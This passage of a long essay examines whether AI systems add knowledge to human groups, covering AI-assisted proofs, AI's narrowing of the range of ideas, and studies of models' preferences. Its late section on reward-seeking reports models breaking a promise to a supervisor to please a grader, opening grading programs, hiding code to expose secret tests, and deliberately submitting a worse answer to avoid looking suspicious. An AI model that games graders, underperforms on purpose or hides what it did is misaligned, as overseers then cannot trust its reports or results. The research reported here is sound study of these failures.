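| someone verifies it | yes, experts | yes, computers |
| someone explains it clearly | under way | partial drafts |
| the field absorbs it | just begun | no |
| it enters the textbooks | no | no |

Tao regards the last stage as the most valuable, because many applications become possible only once people have digested a theory. AI systems benefit too, since they train on theories that people have already digested. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that authors who couldn't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it.

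Better prose won't necessarily solve this. Tao observes that human authors leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. He learned a lot by struggling through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers. AI-written proofs often cover the routine parts at length and the new ones only briefly. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had the same complaint about an OpenAI proof in quantum information. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the technical crux was deep inside the paper, introduced "as if this were the obvious thing to do".

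Mathematicians can use the result of an unexplained proof, but they can't apply its idea elsewhere. In this case, the difficulty may be temporary. The mathematician Kit Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), compares the proof to Move 37, a move by AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. Go players could try out that move straight away, but number theorists first need a version of the proof that is short enough to study.

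They immediately began work on one, with help from AI. McBurnett lists a rewrite by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic that is about 58 times shorter, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps it assumes without proof. Rubinstein had Claude, Codex and Gemini draft a 265-page guide, but its argument still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Alpöge probably made the original harder than necessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the figure was about 60,000. He added that most of it was probably unnecessary.

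### Were Alpöge and Claude a human group with tools?

In the passages of his announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he directed the work towards combining two quite different ideas from a simplified problem, one of which was already new. He says he also found the right setting for trying the same approach on the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". Claude suggested the length of the chain of theta lifts, one of dozens of suggestions that amazed him.

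According to a Quanta Magazine column, the proof is unusual among recent AI results because it seems to have needed its human expert. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Torres.

A number theorist using the AI model he already has is a very small human group with tools. On that reading, the proof shows how much such a group can achieve, not what a more advanced system would add. But Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and other number theorists may not have had the same models or as much computing power. To them, he may have been working with an advanced system.

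In early August, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in the process it raised the share of the zeros known to lie on the critical line to at least 67.2%. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet them, Scientific American reports. The copies also explored ideas themselves. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one that Claude had assigned a particular approach. The copy found that the approach led nowhere, then reused the same mathematical object in a way that its instructions hadn't suggested.

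The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said at the time that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. He may well have been right, since the November proof took a different route. Anthropic itself described the August work as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

Mathematicians without AI had failed to settle the hypothesis for 167 years. One of them, Alessandro Masullo, had spent more than a decade on his own draft, which was 940 pages long when Alpöge made his announcement. About ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean. They found that 293 statements were false as printed and that the argument was circular, because a crucial step was equivalent to the hypothesis.

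Alpöge and Claude may each have had something that the other lacked, but other things also changed between August and November. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a result on "Stepanov determinants" that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the pair had a starting point that nobody had in August. A proper test would be to give other number theorists the same version of Claude for six weeks, and to give Claude the same six weeks and October results without a number theorist.

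### What experts could have found with a hint

Expert opinions on whether people could have made a discovery made by AI go out of date quickly. Many of the best-known concern the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing, for example, give 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. The combinatorialist Noga Alon, in comments published by OpenAI, called the answer surprising and said that the construction applied "fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory" in a clever way. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest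 math breakthrough yet* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto considered it the only interesting result that AI had produced autonomously up to then.

Mathematicians disagreed about how original the proof was. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in The Decoder, took it as evidence that AI models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, replied that the proof contained no fundamentally new geometry. Both can be right, because using algebraic number theory to arrange points on a plane is an original idea even if every tool involved is old. Under the classification used for quasi-Riemann, the discovery was a new connection rather than a new concept.

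On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems. Less than two weeks later, Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, reviewed AI's record in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He noticed that its most famous results were nearly all examples or counterexamples, meaning single objects with some surprising property rather than proofs that every object of some kind behaves in a certain way.

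He doubted that the logical form of the problems explained this. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Efim Gluskin proved that in every dimension there are two shapes of a certain kind that are very unlike each other. Both results have the form "for every number, certain objects exist", yet mathematicians call Vinogradov's a theorem and Gluskin's an example.

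Gowers suggested that it had more to do with how the systems search. Language models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts, which is a good way to find some kinds of examples. People make fewer attempts but have what he called a "nose" for which ones are worth continuing. The difference matters most in long searches. If a search has six steps with ten options at each, a computer can try all million paths. With twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ paths, far too many to try, but a mathematician who can rule out eight of the ten options at every step has only 2²⁰ left, or about a million.

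His evidence was informal. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often replied that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. He also said that experts were often amazed at first by AI's successes, then realised that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it fairly easily "with the right small hint".

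That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the hint may be the whole contribution. Suppose one of 1,000 known tools will solve a problem and an expert needs a month to try each one. A one-line hint naming the right tool could save up to 83 years of searching. If nobody in the group can supply that hint, a system that does has added a lot, even if the tool is ordinary.

Gowers did have personal knowledge of the baseline for one of the ten problems, which was about how many points one can join in pairs, using a given number of colours, without making a triangle of a single colour. He had worked on an equivalent problem many years before, in what turned out to be the right direction.

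Gowers also said he would be convinced that AI had overcome its apparent weakness if it produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem. In the card game Set, players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in every feature, and the largest collection without such a triple has 20 of the 81 cards. The cap-set problem asks how fast these collections can grow as the number of features rises. The 2016 solution gave a far stronger bound than earlier work and used a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying. It led to a burst of further work as others learned what the method could do.

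Gowers warned that his post might soon be interesting only as a record of early August, and by the end of November the pattern he described no longer held, because the quasi-Riemann and Riemann hypotheses are theorems rather than counterexamples. His explanation has held up better, at least for the quasi-Riemann proof, since one would expect a system with very wide knowledge to find hidden links between old ideas. The proof of the full hypothesis might pass his test, but mathematicians can't say until they know what the method is and whether it works elsewhere.

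Inaccurate forecasts are another reason to be careful with expert judgements of what is within reach. In March, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. According to Williams, Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a solution in about 2035. People who misjudge by decades when a proof will arrive with AI's help may be just as wrong about when it would have arrived without it.

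### When somebody else was already close

If two groups make the same discovery within weeks of each other, the world would have had it soon without either one. Such timing is often better evidence than an expert's opinion about whether a discovery would have happened anyway. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the speed of a fluid can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026).

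Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Alpöge. In the same article, he says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it, and says that what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force.

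The dispute matters much more for credit than for the comparison with human groups that have tools. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach. If OpenAI is right, two groups were working on the problem independently, one of them mathematicians using AI. Either way, mathematicians using AI were close behind OpenAI, and 73 days after its announcement they were ahead. But AI also did much of the work on the later proof, so the episode doesn't show that mathematicians with older tools were close.

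A similar dispute arose in biology. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that the team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company implied. Anthropic told the *New York Times* in September that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

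Here, too, a group of people using an AI model, the Copenhagen team, had the finding first. The agents may have added speed. The name "CRISPR-like" suggests that biologists could describe the system with concepts they already had. In early October nobody yet knew what the system did, so an unfamiliar function could still require new ones.

Researchers can also test AI on discoveries that people have already made. First Proof, a project that Tao describes, collects research problems from mathematicians who have solved them but never put the solutions online. In its second batch, at least one of four AI systems solved seven out of ten problems to the satisfaction of expert referees, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Because the project counts failures as well as successes, it gives a fairer picture of ability than company announcements do. But because people have already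 solved every problem in it, the project can't reveal a discovery that they would have missed.

The attack on HAWK is the best case on the other side. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack in 60 hours that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so a cut from 128 bits to 64 would reduce that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the following day.

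The reviewers had every reason to look for such an attack but did not find it in two years, and no rival team had the same result. Suppose that reviewers have the same chance of finding a flaw in any given month. If they would need one year on average, the flaw has only a 14% chance of surviving two years of review. If they would need ten years, the chance is 82%. The flaw was therefore probably not one that reviewers would ordinarily catch within months, but two years is too short to distinguish a flaw they would have found in ten years from one they would never have found.

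For most of those two years, the reviewers also had weaker AI models than the one that found the attack. The researcher who worked with Claude also guided it, with prompts that asked for "genuinely hard findings" instead of easy ones (Willison, 2026). Willison also asks how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without success when it announced its ten solutions in August, and the same question applies to attacks on other cryptographic systems. The Claude work on HAWK cost about $100,000. A fairer comparison than two years of ordinary review would be to give that sum to a few cryptographers with the tools they had in early 2026, and ask them to break a scheme whose flaw only its discoverers knew.

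## What using AI does to the variety of human ideas

Cryptographers who get a powerful AI system may never pursue some ideas they would have pursued without it. A system's net contribution to a group is therefore what it adds minus what it displaces. Experiments that pool human and AI answers can miss the displacement. In Zöller and colleagues' study, for example, the physicians never saw the models' diagnoses, so those diagnoses could not have influenced their own.

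### When every member improves and the group gets worse

Suppose 25 people estimate how many visitors a festival will attract. Each person is typically off by 10,000, and their errors are unrelated to one another. An AI model is typically off by 6,000, and its errors are unrelated to theirs.

| What people do | One person's typical error | Typical error of the group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| answer without the model | 10 | 2.0 |
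| move halfway towards the model's answer | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| answer alone, then give the model 10% of the weight | 10 | 1.9 |

When everyone moves halfway toward the model's answer, each person becomes much more accurate, but the group's average gets worse. Averaging cancels most of the people's own errors, but half of the model's error, typically 3, remains in every answer, and adding more people can't reduce it. With these figures, consulting the model makes the average more accurate for groups of up to eight people and less accurate for larger ones.

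The last row shows that the model could add 0.1, while consulting it displaced 1.3, for a net loss of 1.2. Yet each member is now more accurate, so nobody has a personal reason to stop consulting it.

### Whether models' errors reach human forecasters

The 25 people could consult different models, but that would help only if the models made different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Their errors, measured as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), had correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 between pairs of models. At the average of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result.

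Spiro contrasts these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people from earlier research. The comparison may be unfair, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes everyone's error in the same direction. If two people each put a coin's chance of heads at 40% or 60% at random, their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The models also had to answer without access to the news. Still, the combined human forecast on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084, about half that of the best model, so much of the models' shared error was probably avoidable with better information.

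Spiro tested whether such errors had spread to people by examining 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Human forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also moved towards what happened. After controlling for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site combines their forecasts with a median, which can hide a minority who copy AI. A bigger problem is that the later forecasts date from early 2023, before any of the three models had been released, so the result is poor evidence about people who consult AI today.

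Spiro also compared how much people and models overestimated the chance of a yes in each of five subjects. On questions settled before ChatGPT, both overestimated most on technology, by about 25 percentage points, and the correlation between their errors across subjects was 0.87. On later questions it was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models learned their biases from people. If so, someone who consults a model may get confirmation of a mistake that a colleague would have challenged. Spiro's conclusion is plausible, but with only five subjects, chance could easily explain the change between the two periods.

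### Models that learn from one another's output

Developers train new models partly on web text that older models wrote, so mistakes and omissions can build up from one generation to the next. This could lead to *knowledge collapse*, in which what a community knows shrinks to a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether having more distinct models slows this process.

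Hodel and West trained one small model on a fixed collection of Wikipedia text, or divided the text equally among 2, 4 or 16 copies, which diverged as they trained on different parts. Each model then wrote continuations of passages from its own part. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the new text, divided it equally among the models, and trained them on it. They ran ten rounds and measured after each one how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they hadn't been trained on.

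A single model did best for the first two or three rounds because it was trained on the whole collection, but it then deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly because each was trained on only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved as the rounds went on. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. When Hodel and West used models nearly three times as large, the single model collapsed faster and sixteen did best. Replacing 10% of the artificial text with original text in every round slowed the collapse but hardly changed the best number of models.

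Their explanation is that a model learns little from text it wrote itself, because that text repeats the model's errors, while text from a model with different training can fill gaps. Dividing the text among several models also limits how much bad text each one trains on once quality has fallen.

These models were thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, and no people took part in the experiment. The results support using models with different training. Buying from different companies doesn't guarantee that, since Spiro's three models came from three companies and still made similar errors.

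### More papers, fewer topics

Scientists seem to face the same kind of choice as the festival forecasters. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 for research that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

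Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by converting papers to embeddings, drawing batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measuring the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest member. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular problems without building on each other's work. The most likely cause is the availability of data, since scientists used AI most in areas that had plenty of it, while a topic's funding and earlier influence made almost no difference.

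The 4.63% figure is a difference between two sets of papers, not a measure of how much AI has narrowed science, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total. Papers that share any specialised method, such as X-ray crystallography, would probably cover less ground than papers in general. AI reduced variety only if its users would otherwise have studied a wider range of topics, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Most of the AI in their data was also older machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than chatbots. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar concentration on few topics in a collection of 227 million works, along with more citations and, in most fields, more retractions.

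Newer systems also propose research ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave sets of five related papers to five kinds of AI agent, including one based on Co-Scientist, and asked for novel ideas. The 219,655 ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same research areas. They were also closer to the five papers than later human work citing those papers was. About 90% proposed a method that the five papers lacked, but only 10.5% addressed a new question. Ideas from GPT-5.4, the most capable of the five models tested, were the most similar to one another. No scientists worked with the agents, so the study doesn't show what happens when a researcher picks the best of a hundred ideas and reworks it.

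### Better stories that resemble one another

Experiments can establish what AI causes by randomly assigning who gets to use it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Readers who didn't know which writers had access to AI rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1% more novel than those of unaided writers. The least creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

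The stories written with AI were also more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, their similarity to the average story rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one AI idea and by 0.72 points when they could get up to five. Doshi and Hauser also express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided writers. Some later papers mistakenly report that similarity itself rose by 10.7%, which overstates a small effect.

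Other experiments found bigger effects. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.40 to 1.33. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an extreme case in which people designed toys with or without ChatGPT. Only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were distinct from all the others, compared with 100% of those produced without it.

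But the loss isn't inevitable. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, noticed that Doshi and Hauser had generated all their story ideas with near-identical prompts. They repeated the experiment, but had one model generate ideas as ten invented characters with different backgrounds and ways of thinking. The resulting stories were about as varied as those of unaided writers, although with only 97 stories in total, a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

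AI can increase variety when it contributes as one participant among many. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories through networks of people, AI models, or both. The AI-only network began with the most varied stories but gradually lost variety. The mixed network began with about as much variety as the human one and ended with the most varied stories.

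### The warning about monocultures, and the replies

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of a *monoculture of knowing*, in which science could come to depend on the questions and methods that suit AI tools. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour because they are easy to run online. Messeri and Crockett also fear a *monoculture of knowers*, in which AI replaces people whose training and experience differ. Scientists might not notice either loss, because the many new results could convince them that they were exploring every testable hypothesis when they were exploring only those that AI can test.

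AI research tends to gather where data is plentiful, which fits this account. The idea that scientists don't notice is still a conjecture, because none of these studies asked them how widely they thought they were searching. Messeri and Crockett add that better models won't remove the danger, and that more convincing ones may increase it by encouraging misplaced trust. Crockett (2026) repeats the concern about language models, arguing that they entrench dominant viewpoints while hiding them.

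Researchers have tested some of the possible remedies:

- **Varied models or prompts.** These preserved variety in Wan and Kalman's stories. They did less for research ideas, because even a mixture of ideas from different models in Tang and Yang's study was less varied than human papers.
- **Independent first answers.** The nearest test is *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), which measured how similar stories were in genre. Similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.59 when AI did the creative work and people only approved it, but it didn't rise when people helped to develop the ideas and outlines. A direct test would decide at random whether people saw the AI's suggestions before or after writing down their own.
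- **Assigned dissent.** There seems to be no test with people who use AI. Among AI agents, Arman's prompts to challenge the consensus helped with one model but not with another. In Tang and Yang's study, the agents that debated proposals in assigned roles produced the least varied ideas.

*A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) accepts that AI makes ideas within a field more alike, but argues that people may find it easier to combine ideas from distant fields if AI puts every field's knowledge into the same standard form. They would still have to question and rework what AI gives them. The argument is theoretical. The quasi-Riemann proof shows that AI can find surprising combinations, but it does not show that people who use AI find more of them.

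### What would remain with a more advanced system

Much of the variety is lost because many people now put similar requests to the same few models and accept the first answer. Begin and colleagues found that feedback training also makes a model's answers more alike. Developers and users could change these practices with today's models, and greater capability alone wouldn't change them.

Any system that many people consult, however advanced, will give them some errors in common, but that doesn't have to make the group less accurate. If the festival model's typical error fell from 6 to 1, moving halfway towards its answer would reduce the group's error from 2.0 to 1.1. With 25 people, moving halfway helps once the model's error is below about 3.5. Copying the model's answer would reduce the group's error to 1, but all 25 people would then give the same figure, and nobody's estimate would reveal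 it if the model were badly wrong about one festival.

Advanced AI may not draw research towards familiar topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which AI of limited power makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. In these models, scientists turn to more novel work once the AI is capable enough. Hao and colleagues recommend building systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data. If plentiful data attracts AI-assisted research, a system that collected data on neglected questions could widen the range of topics studied.

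## Whether AI systems bring aims of their own

Whoever decides which neglected questions deserve new data will choose according to their own aims. Comparing answers to questions chosen in advance reveals little about those aims, so researchers have to study them in other ways.

### How aims change what people learn

Suppose a factory releases a solvent into a river. Its manager and a woman who lives downstream read the same report, and both conclude there is a 20% chance the solvent is making people ill. Each can call it harmful, call it safe, or pay for a study that would settle the question. They differ only in how bad each mistake would be for them.

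| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger | Expected cost of calling it harmful | Expected cost of calling it safe | Cost of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| manager | 4 | 1 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| resident | 1 | 9 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 0.5 |

The manager loses least by calling the solvent safe and looking no further, while the resident loses least by running the study. If the study finds harm, she learns something he never would have, although they started with the same evidence and neither reasoned badly. They would probably ask different questions too. She might want to test garden wells, while he might want to know whether a cheaper solvent cleans as effectively.

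Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, worked backwards from language models' decisions to infer how bad the models treat different outcomes as being. They described patients to the models, asked how likely a disease was, and separately asked for a decision: ill, not ill, or defer. From these answers they estimated how heavily each model weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The estimated weights accounted for 82.2% of the decisions made by one version of GPT-5. But when the researchers put a model's own probability estimate into the prompt, it deferred less often, so the weights it acted on had changed without any new facts about the patient.

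### Whether an AI system has a standpoint

Standpoint theorists, such as the philosophers Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding, argue that a person's social position can give access to evidence that others miss. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as domestic servants for white American families. They saw those families close up but remained outsiders, so they could notice things that the families had reasons to overlook. Standpoint theorists usually add that position alone isn't enough, and that people reach a standpoint by comparing their experiences and working out what explains them. For example, the woman by the river and her neighbours begin to have a standpoint when they discover that they all get headaches on the same days.

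A language model has read accounts by people in many positions, but a human group can read those too. A chatbot also receives some evidence of its own, since huge numbers of people tell it about their problems, perhaps including things they would hide from a doctor. But a model doesn't automatically carry what one user tells it into conversations with others. The company that stores the conversations is better placed to learn from them.

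It is even less clear that a model has anything at stake. In *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use*, Zhao, Li and Zhang (2026) argue that AI "can simulate positions, but it does not truly possess them". A model will support or criticise the same position, depending on the request. When people in an organisation disagree, their positions reflect their interests and they have to live with the results, whereas a model loses nothing if a project it recommended fails.

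Zhao and colleagues also suggest testing where a chatbot's apparent personality comes from by keeping its stored memories but switching to a different model. If the personality persists, it came mainly from the memories.

A system that can argue any side may still have preferences, just as barristers argue for whoever hires them and still have opinions of their own. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in the internal activations of two models that predicted which of two tasks they would choose. In one of them, Gemma 3 27B, shifting the activations along that direction changed the choice. A direction found while the model acted as an ordinary assistant also predicted and steered its choices when it played an evil character, whose preferences tended to be the reverse of the assistant's. The model seems to use some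 of the same machinery to rank options for each character, while the prompt affects which options rank highest. This fits Zhao and colleagues' point that a model's position depends on its role, but it also shows that something inside the model produces the preferences.

### Measuring what models prefer

Perhaps training gives models stable preferences that appear even when nobody assigns them a role. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented the pairs in both orders and gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

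Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap into a probability. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. The preferences of more capable models were also more alike, probably because the models learned from much of the same text. No developer would have wanted some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

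Those choices had no consequences, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. The paper defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a set number of times and doing it twice as many times. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of writing. This difference was larger in more capable models.

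In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker. This effect would lower a model's chance of choosing a question from 50% to 14%. Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones that Wang and colleagues had designed to show what models write when they can write anything. Given that freedom, the models mostly wrote contemplative essays, often about memory or attention. They differed more when they had a web browser and programming tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

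An aversion to unwelcome truths would be one of the worst aims a new member could bring to a research group, because it would steer the group away from questions it may already be avoiding. Consulting several models might not help much, because they ranked question types similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79. Plenty of people also dislike tedious work and giving bad news, and Wang and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show how unusual the models' preferences are.

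It's also unclear how much these preferences influence behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first ranked outcomes by how much each of seven models preferred them, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of choices that hadn't been used to make them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. AI judges compared pairs of entries without knowing what the prompts had offered.

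| First entry's prompt | Second entry's prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| an outcome the model ranked high | one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| calls the model "world-class" | calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| urges the model to do well | no such urging | 76.8% |
| a harmful cause | no cause | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no clear difference, although a plain instruction to try hard did. The last row suggests that the models didn't ignore the sponsor, but developers had probably trained them to avoid such causes. Zhou and Ackerman mention a related study by the UK AI Security Institute, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In that study, models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they worked.

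Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models did so between 48% and 100% of the time, and such answers are often sensible. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does, which suggests that a model switches between sets of preferences. Together, these studies provide good evidence that models are disposed towards some kinds of work, but weak evidence that they pursue the same aims from one situation to the next.

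### An aim that nobody chose

Developers train models by rewarding output that a grader, usually an automatic one, scores highly. They want good work, but a model may learn to aim for high scores instead. The two aims lead to the same behavior as long as the grader gives high scores only to good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents to tell the two aims apart. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and taught the other the reverse. They then had each copy promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and choose between keeping that promise and finishing a programming task.

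| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

By late in training, the model's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The versions tested came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the public product. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style. On average, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

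An aim like this is a poor source of new questions, because it directs a system towards whatever the grader scores. It can still produce knowledge if the grader is good. For example, a system that aims to pass a proof checker has to find valid proofs. With a flawed grader, the system will pursue answers that look correct. If a grader wrongly passes 10% of bad answers, and its mistakes are independent, a system that tries ten different bad answers will get at least one through about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

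Seeking approval gives a system a reason to find the grader's weaknesses. Some versions of o3 opened the grading program, and GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Test designers could learn from this, and it may be the closest current systems come to having a standpoint. But a system that benefits from a flaw has no reason to report it. Højmark and colleagues mention a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

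### Aims from other environments

If ordinary training can produce an aim nobody chose, training in a very different environment might produce aims that no person has. *What might superintelligences value?*, published by Oxford University Press, examines this possibility through two philosophical traditions. In one, followers of David Hume hold that learning about the world tells you how to get what you want, but not what to want. If they are right, systems built to make paperclips, prove theorems or comfort lonely people could become extremely knowledgeable and still want completely different things.

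According to the essay, followers of Immanuel Kant expect the desires of rational beings to converge as they learn. But the essay warns that these desires might converge on values in which people don't matter. Highly advanced systems would then share aims that differ from people's, so a second system would add no new ones. Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, even argues that every intelligence seeks to preserve its autonomy and keep itself running, aims that people already have.

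No experiment has settled whether AI systems bring aims of their own, but the similarity among current models suggests that more training on the same text won't produce very different aims. A system that had to keep its own solar panels working on the Moon, like one of Stephen Kosslyn's Far AIs, would be more likely to develop them, since it would be in an unusual position and have something at stake. It would need to know how dust sticks to glass, and might investigate this long before people thought it worthwhile.

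### Different aims and trustworthy advice

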